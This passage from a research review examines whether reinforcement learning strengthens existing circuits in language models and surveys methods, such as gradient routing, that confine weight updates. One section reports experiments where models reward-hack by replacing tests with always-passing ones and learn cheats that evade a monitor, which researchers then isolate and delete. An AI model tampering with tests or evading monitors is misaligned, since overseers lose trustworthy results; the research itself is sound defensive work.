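Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training from the start with all the others frozen. With PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, the second model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the first 69.8%. About 90% of the two models' weights matched, and all of them matched when differences of up to 0.0001 were allowed. The full match is weak evidence of similarity if training moved most weights by less than 0.0001. The researchers also needed a complete training run to find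 out which weights to train.

"Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models" attributes sparse weight updates mainly to training on answers the model already finds likely. Supervised training on a Qwen model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. The paper also estimates that 72% of the weights in a PRIME run were never updated, which would fit the claim that gradient updates reinforce only the computations active at the time of reward.

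### What rounding hides

Later measurements contradict that estimate. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, yet about 99% of the weights the model computes with are unchanged after each step.

The reason is that language models usually compute with weights rounded to bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes, which for a weight of 0.02 is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reward training, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before the change affected the model's computation. Most training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights,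 where these small steps add up. In programs that store only the rounded weights, the small steps are lost, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that engineers need a larger learning rate to compensate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already called the sparsity a surface artefact in *The Path Not Taken*. They pointed out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between bfloat16 values depend on the size of the weight. Using a test that allows for this, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reward training. The lowest figures came from the ProRL models, which had unusually long training on varied tasks. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights more precisely removed most of the sparsity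 without improving performance.

Supervised finetuning left under 19% of weights unchanged on the same test, so reward training makes smaller changes. This is partly because reward training becomes unstable at higher learning rates.

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding explains everything, because the visible changes fall in consistent places. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They argue that the structure of the pretrained weights directs updates away from the directions that carry most of a layer's signal.

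Zhu and colleagues tested this by rotating the internal coordinates of some layers, which leaves the model's outputs the same, and repeating the training. In those layers, the set of weights that changed overlapped with the set from the original run only at the level of chance. They conclude that the pretrained structure causes the pattern. A simpler explanation is that the rotation gave each weight a new role, so there was no longer any reason for the same positions to change. Either way, different weights changed even though the network was carrying out the same computations as before, so a map of the changed weights is a poor guide to which computations training strengthened.

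### Few weights, many circuits

Even a perfect map of which weights changed wouldn't show how many circuits had changed. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, changing one weight per output alters only 0.1% of the million weights, but it can affect everything the layer produces. Features in language models are often spread across all of a layer's inputs. If training strengthens such a feature's effect on all the outputs, all million weights change, but the layer responds differently only to that feature.

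A better measure of this is the rank of the change, which is the number of independent input patterns to which the layer's response has changed. An update from one input has a rank of one under the single-weight rule, because each weight's change is one sending activation times one error signal. Strengthening a few features should therefore produce a low rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found ranks above 99% of the maximum, which at face value is evidence against selective strengthening.

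But rounding can also raise the rank. Suppose training adds the same small amount to all four weights of a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The change in each output then depends only on the sum of the inputs, so the weight change has rank one. If rounding removes two of the four changes, the remaining two may connect different inputs to different outputs, which makes the rank two. Zhu and colleagues also cite a report that training can work equally well when engineers restrict the change in each weight matrix to rank one. The high rank may therefore have little to do with what the model learned.

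### Comparing the circuits

Several groups have compared the circuits directly. A common method is to estimate how much cutting each connection between two parts of the network would change the output. The connections with the largest estimated effects are treated as the circuit for that task.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the importance of connections in four pairs of models, using mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. After PPO or GRPO, the average connection was usually more important, as expected if training strengthened existing circuits. But importance also tended to be spread more evenly, whereas strengthening only the circuits that earned reward should have concentrated it in them. DPO had weaker and less consistent effects. The method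 treated each large block of the network as a single part, so it would have missed a shift from one circuit to another inside a block.

Other studies look at attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer science questions, first by imitation and then with rewards. The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The new circuit included 52% of these heads after imitation alone and about 68% after reward training.

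Each circuit contains about half of all the heads, so even random circuits of the same sizes would include 46% and 51% of the original heads. Imitation therefore kept barely more of the old circuit than expected by chance, while reward training kept noticeably more.

The same study contains a fairly direct test of the slogan, although that wasn't its purpose. If reward strengthens the heads a model already relies on, the most important heads should gain the most. But the correlation between a head's importance before training and its change during reward training was 0.02, practically zero. The test covered only one model, and it may have missed some strengthening because a head already fully in the circuit couldn't gain any more on this measure.

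In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) mapped a Qwen model's circuit every 100 training steps. During supervised training, many heads joined the circuit and stayed there. Fewer joined during GRPO, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues call these heads "emergent", but all of them were in the network from the start. A head just below the circuit's cut-off would look new if training strengthened it just enough to cross.

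It is also unclear what these heads do. When Park and colleagues amplified one set of them by 30% in the original model, its score on a mathematics test rose from 56 to 60, but halving their strength instead raised it to 63.

Whether training keeps the same circuit may depend on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared a model's circuits for different inputs within one task. For a typical task, about 89% of the large components in one input's circuit belonged to a core shared across inputs, but there was almost no shared core at the level of single units.

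### Rebuilding the trained model from the old one

If reward training mostly uses circuits the model already has, it should be possible to get the trained model's performance from the original model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of models. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction that made the original model take that kind of step when added to its activations.

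The original model then wrote the answers. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which direction to add. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one using rewards and the other by imitating a stronger model (distillation).

| Training and test | Original model | Original model with steering | Trained model |
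|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, easier test (GSM8K) | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Rewards, harder test (MATH-500) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation, easier test | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| Distillation, harder test | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the improvement from reward training and 11% of that from distillation. In the reward-trained pairs, it affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Steering in random directions made the original model worse, and choosing the kind of reasoning step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model *when* to use reasoning steps it can already perform.

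This is the best evidence for the strengthening view, but the original model had substantial help from the trained model, which ran alongside it and chose the steps. The researchers had also fitted the directions to predict the trained model's words. Determining when to check a result may require new circuits. On the harder test, about 40% of the large model's improvement remained unexplained.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) concludes that reasoning finetuning in general, including in models that learned by imitation, reorganises a model's internal dynamics globally. This is compatible with the finding that models learn to run old steps at new times, since that would also change the dynamics.

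### The dispute over new abilities

A model that only learns when to use old abilities shouldn't be able to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reward-trained models did better than their original versions with a single attempt, but the original models did better with many. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers found that distillation, however, could add new reasoning patterns.

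Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training makes it solve six of them every time and the other four never, its score rises from 10% to 60% with one attempt per problem but falls from nearly 100% to 60% with 64.

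When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses include the right one 64% of the time. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the original model could do the reasoning.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave a model tasks it could not have memorised. The model first learned individual functions that change a string of letters. It then received rewards for predicting the result of applying one function after another. It learned to handle unseen combinations, including longer ones than any in its reward training. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce the ability to handle new combinations or the transfer to another task.

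Other attempts to get similar results have had mixed success. In *OMEGA* (2025), models rewarded for mathematical skills one at a time mostly failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills could leave a model unable to combine them. This may explain why the *OMEGA* results differed from those of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded the combinations themselves.

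That doesn't explain *Select and Improve* (2026), which rewarded a model for solving problems with three to five linked parts and found no improvement unless the model had already imitated two-part examples. Perhaps the model produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce. If it gets each part right 10% of the time, it solves a three-part problem once in 1,000 attempts and a five-part problem once in 100,000.

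Rewards also seem to produce only some kinds of novelty. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), success on programming problems that needed unfamiliar combinations of skills rose from near zero to 60–70%, but success on problems that needed a different kind of solution stayed near zero.

### How old steps become new solutions

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a puzzle in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing groups of letters with a single letter, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter. Solving the harder puzzles one rule at a time would exceed the length limit, so the model had to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a".

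On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, it solved puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at the single rules. Valid merged steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and the model then reused them in other puzzles.

Ordinary policy gradients can produce this result, even though they can only reinforce answers the model samples, because training on easier puzzles can make the individual steps more likely. Suppose a hard puzzle needs three merged steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It solves the puzzle once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. But it solves an easier puzzle that needs only one merged step 1% of the time, and rewarding those successes could raise the step's probability to 50%.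 If the other two steps improve in the same way, the model solves the hard puzzle 12.5% of the time, and has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful answers. It produced plenty of merged steps, but many were invalid. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including steps that didn't help, while GRPO compares successes with failures. If a bad step appears in two of eight correct answers and five of eight wrong ones, GRPO lowers its probability overall. Imitation discards the wrong answers, so it still copies the step from the two correct ones.

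Training before the rewards began made a large difference. Models that had practised long chains of replacements later learned to merge them. A model that had seen about as many replacements, but fewer in a row, did much worse.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 problems, the trained model also correctly used a simplification that neither the examples nor the reward training had required.

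Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, as further evidence that long training can enable models to solve some problems they couldn't solve before. Zhu and colleagues also found the most changed weights in the ProRL models, so findings from short runs may underestimate how much reward training can build. But Abdulsalam and colleagues examined only what their models wrote. A merged step in the written output could come from a new circuit, or from two old circuits that now run one after the other before the model writes anything.

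### Shards as recurring updates

Jacob Drori has suggested looking for shards in the weight updates themselves. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard refers to "similar" past reinforcement events. To make "similar" precise, Drori proposes recording the weight changes from many updates and training a sparse autoencoder on them. Each direction in the autoencoder's dictionary that recurs across updates would be a shard.

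The main obstacle is size, since a dictionary of 1,000 directions for a model with a billion weights would contain a trillion numbers. Drori suggests using only some of the weights, or compressing the directions. It might also be impossible to rebuild an update from a small number of directions. Drori was somewhat encouraged by the sparse changes that Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but the later work on rounding makes them much less encouraging. Also, an update that changes few weights need not be a mixture of few recurring directions.

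Nobody appears to have published an attempt to decompose a model's weights during reward training. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to assign credit to tokens during reward training, but its dictionary describes activations, and the researchers fix it before training starts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits all 72 main weight matrices of the small language model GPT-2 into a total of 442,368 components. This shows that decomposing weights is feasible at this scale, but the paper studied a finished model and didn't involve rewards.

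Drori's definition doesn't specify whether a shard existed before the first reward, since a recurring direction could strengthen an old circuit, weaken a competitor or build something new. Researchers could find out by comparing the directions with the components of the pretrained weights. If most of the directions only enlarged existing components, that would be much better evidence for selective strengthening than a count of unchanged weights.

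## Can an update be confined to one part of a network?

Drori proposes looking for structure in the updates that ordinary training produces. Other researchers decide in advance which weights each training example may change, then check whether the learning stayed in those weights. Keeping it there takes a good deal of intervention in practice, but would take very little if ordinary updates for separate skills already kept to separate circuits.

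### Masks on the backward pass

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method for confining updates to part of a network. An engineer reserves a region of the network for some skill and labels the training examples that involve it. Each example runs through the whole network as usual. During backpropagation, the training program multiplies the gradients by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on the example's label. A value of 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it, so a labelled example changes only the reserved region. After training, the engineer can delete the region by setting its outputs to zero and see how much of the skill remains.

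The masks override the usual credit assignment, so if a mask blocks a unit's gradients, the update does not reinforce that unit, even if it contributed most to the rewarded action.

A region of a network can acquire an ability without getting any updates for it. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, on handwritten digits. The digits 0–4 could update only one half of the code, and 5–9 only the other. The researchers then trained new decoders to rebuild all the digits from the half reserved for 5–9. The average error was 0.08 for 5–9 and 0.09 for 0–4, so that half held almost as much information about the digits it was supposed to exclude. An autoencoder trained only on 5–9 could encode 0–4 just as well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. The halves separated the two groups of digits only when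 the researchers added penalties, chiefly one on large values in the code. The error for 0–4 then rose to 0.33, while the error for 5–9 was 0.07.

### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training program could distinguish the diamond from the ghost only if the square the agent reached was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were.

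The policy contained two sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that set how much each contributed. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE and gave the same reward for reaching either square. When the program had a label for the square reached, a mask allowed only the matching expert to change, and an extra training term pushed the gate to favour that expert. All other episodes produced ordinary updates. After training, the researchers switched off the expert for the ghost square.

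With 5% oversight, the remaining policy did about as well as rival methods did with six times as much. One rival agent, which lost reward for reaching a ghost under oversight, learned to avoid those ghosts and walk to nearby ones without oversight. The routed policy had the milder fault of still walking into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

Without the masks, the experts did not reliably specialise, even with the gate still in place. When the masks were kept but the gate was fixed at an equal mix, the experts began to specialise and then, on average, lost the specialisation as training continued. This was probably because both experts ran in every unlabelled episode, so ordinary updates kept changing both.

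### Absorption

Labels are usually incomplete, so some examples of the skill will update the whole network, which could spread the skill throughout it. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained on children's stories, with a region reserved for stories about trees and forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the region reduced the model's ability on such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did.

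A region trained on some examples of a skill also learns from related examples whose updates are not masked, an effect called absorption. In one model, researchers routed only the updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations, and that dimension also came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Their explanation is that training on the labelled examples builds useful features in the region. These features also activate on unlabelled examples and reduce the model's errors there. The rest of the network then has less to learn, which is a useful instance of gradient starvation.

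Absorption seems to require the region to be running. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, in which a specialised module runs only on the labelled examples. The module was off for unlabelled tree stories, so only the rest of the network learned from them. Deleting the module removed the ability only when every tree story had a label. This fits the slogan well, since only active units could learn.

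It is less clear that circuits already in use *attract* further learning. A region could protect the rest of the network by leaving it less to learn, or by taking a larger share of each update. Suppose a skill needs a lead of 3, and training on labelled examples has raised the reserved region's contribution to 1. The whole network then trains on unlabelled examples until the lead reaches 3, and an engineer deletes the region.

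| Method | Reserved region's contribution | Contribution of the rest | Probability of the skilled action after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the labelled examples, with no reserved region | none | 3 | 95% |
| Routing, one weight per region | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Routing, two weights in a row per region | 2.97 | 0.03 | 51% |

With one weight per region, both regions have the same slope and split the remaining 2 points equally. The rest of the network learns less only because there is less to learn. With two weights in a row, each region's contribution grows in proportion to its current size, as the competing motives did earlier. If the rest of the network starts with a contribution of 0.01, the reserved region does nearly all the learning. Both cases would look like absorption in an experiment, but only the second involves attraction.

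The method also made the children's-story model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region at first raised the prediction error (loss) more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on virology text.

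### Stricter masks in language models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked gradients at the activations of certain layers, which disturbed the gradients in earlier layers and still let some weights outside the region change. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of every weight outside the region to zero. It also switches the region off for some ordinary examples, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

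Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, reserving a small part of the network for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was not labelled as Spanish and could update the whole network. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

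The figure may be somewhat too low. Deletion can make Spanish words look extremely improbable even if the model still has some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in the leakage measurements.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. With all masks removed, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved region than in the rest of the network, relative to the size of the weights in each. English text did the opposite. This is fairly direct evidence of attraction. But the measure divides by the size of the weights, so a small region can score highly even if most of the total change happens elsewhere. The rest of the network also received gradients of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients, which they did not measure, must matter as well as their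 size.

Missing labels seem to do less harm than inconsistent ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives each repeated text its own set of reserved units, so that memorised wording collects there. This worked less well when half of the repetitions carried the wrong identity label, which activated the wrong units.

Confinement also makes learning harder. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with a region reserved for biology. Before they deleted that region, the model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing power. Letting biology articles update some shared weights reduced this figure to 30%, but then more biology knowledge remained after deletion. Ordinary training apparently teaches biology well because it can change weights that other subjects use.

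The loss of general knowledge was smaller, equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power. The loss was larger in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, at 38%, compared with 7% when the researchers left out the biology articles instead. In a discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one reader had doubted that such methods could ever keep the overhead of safety below tenfold.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each of several specialised subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, and in their main experiments it also has a 50% chance of updating the shared weights. Raising this chance improves the model's knowledge of the subject but makes the module less separate from the shared weights.

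When half of the training data had no labels, the model without its modules predicted specialised text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled texts instead raised the figure to 85%. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but say that nobody has directly investigated that explanation.

Even perfect filtering leaves a model with some of the ability. In a smaller test with children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. Much of what helps a model predict one kind of story comes from training on other stories, so no mask on the deadline stories could confine it. The advantage of training directly on a subject grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size Roland and colleagues tested.

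### Confining a rewarded cheat

Most of these experiments used text prediction, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that earn rewards for cheating. The researchers froze the original weights and added two sets of new units, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checked each answer for cheating but never changed the reward. Answers that it flagged could update only the set to be deleted, while all other answers updated both sets.

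The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles where it could cheat in three ways. The monitor could detect only one of them, which was replacing the test with a test that always passes. When the researchers subtracted reward for flagged answers, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so on about 26% of puzzles. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the reserved units. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

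For comparison, a model with the same two sets of units but no masks still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion. So ordinary updates put a substantial part of the cheating into both sets, even though either could have learned it alone.

This test provides little evidence about absorption, because the undetected cheats never became common. The model already earned full reward from the kind of cheating the monitor recognised, so other kinds offered little advantage. In some toy environments, a much smaller model used undetected cheats throughout training, and deletion also worked there. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. The reserved units may already have made the undetected cheats likely, so that rewarding those cheats produced only small updates, as with an inoculation prompt. Or the reserved units may have taken a larger share of each update. They call only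 the second explanation absorption and describe their evidence for it as weak. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not separate the two sets as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests attraction more directly. The researcher gave one set of new weights a head start in the direction of cheating, instead of labelling examples, and let it compete for updates. Deleting that set removed about 63% of the cheating, so a head start seems to attract learning. Masks based on labels worked better, removing nearly all of the cheating.

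Routing can also fail in reinforcement learning. If the policy starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest answers to reward. Deleting the reserved units may also remove useful skills, because honest answers update both sets of units. Ward and colleagues normally trained the model a little more with the reserved units switched off. When they skipped this step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments, but did not change significantly in the number puzzles.

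### Experts that no token selects

Some networks confine part of each update without any labels. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves that an expert gets a gradient of exactly zero if the router never selects it for any token in the training data. The layer multiplies each expert's output by 1 if the router selected it and by 0 otherwise, and the same factor multiplies its gradient, so an unselected expert gets no gradient, just like a ReLU unit that is off.

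But all tokens pass through the same attention layers, and the gradient reaches those layers through the selected experts. Rewarding a cooking answer can therefore strengthen the input to an expert that runs only on chemistry questions, just as the robot's trash detector passed a stronger input to the approval unit. The update can also change the router's input, and therefore which experts the router selects.

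Roland and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary routers do not reliably divide work by subject, which fits the gridworld result for a gate without masks.

### Choosing memory slots

Memory layers take the same idea much further. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which one layer looks up information in a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the layer uses the slot, and a value, which the layer adds to its output. For each token, each of the layer's four lookup heads uses the 32 slots whose keys match best.

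Lin and colleagues tried updating every slot that the layer used, which closely follows the rule that learning changes whatever was active. The model still forgot earlier knowledge. It uses some of the active slots for general purposes, such as handling grammar, so changing them to learn one new fact interferes with their other uses.

They therefore update only the slots that a batch of training text uses unusually often, with a score borrowed from document search:

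score = share of the batch's lookups that use the slot × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of general text. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups but also appears in every background batch scores 0.02 × log(1001/1001), which is zero. A slot that receives only 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine background batches scores 0.001 × log(1001/10), or about 0.0046, so it ranks higher. The training program updates the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. Updating 500 slots was enough for single facts.

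Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then measured how far its score had fallen on a separate set of questions:

| What training could change | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The model with selected slots learned the new facts at least as well as the others. This suggests that most of the forgetting in ordinary finetuning comes from changes that weren't needed to learn the new facts. LoRA's result suggests that training few weights is not enough to prevent forgetting if those weights affect every input.

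The comparison is imperfect because the memory model used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. When all three used AdamW, the memory model still forgot less. Plain gradient descent reduced forgetting in the other two as well, but they learned fewer of the new facts. Training all the weights of the memory model caused severe forgetting, so the memory layer alone doesn't explain the result.

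The method needs a sample of the knowledge that the engineer wants to protect. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background, the model forgot significantly more. They tested only factual learning, where it is fairly easy to identify the slots that belong to a fact. They found that, for a typical fact, the layer used about 100 to 500 of the same slots for the question and for every paraphrase of the answer. A skill such as programming may not have such a compact set. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were pretrained without them, and again finds much less forgetting than with full finetuning. It also tests another way of scoring slots, which protects old knowledge better when the new material gives only a weak training signal.
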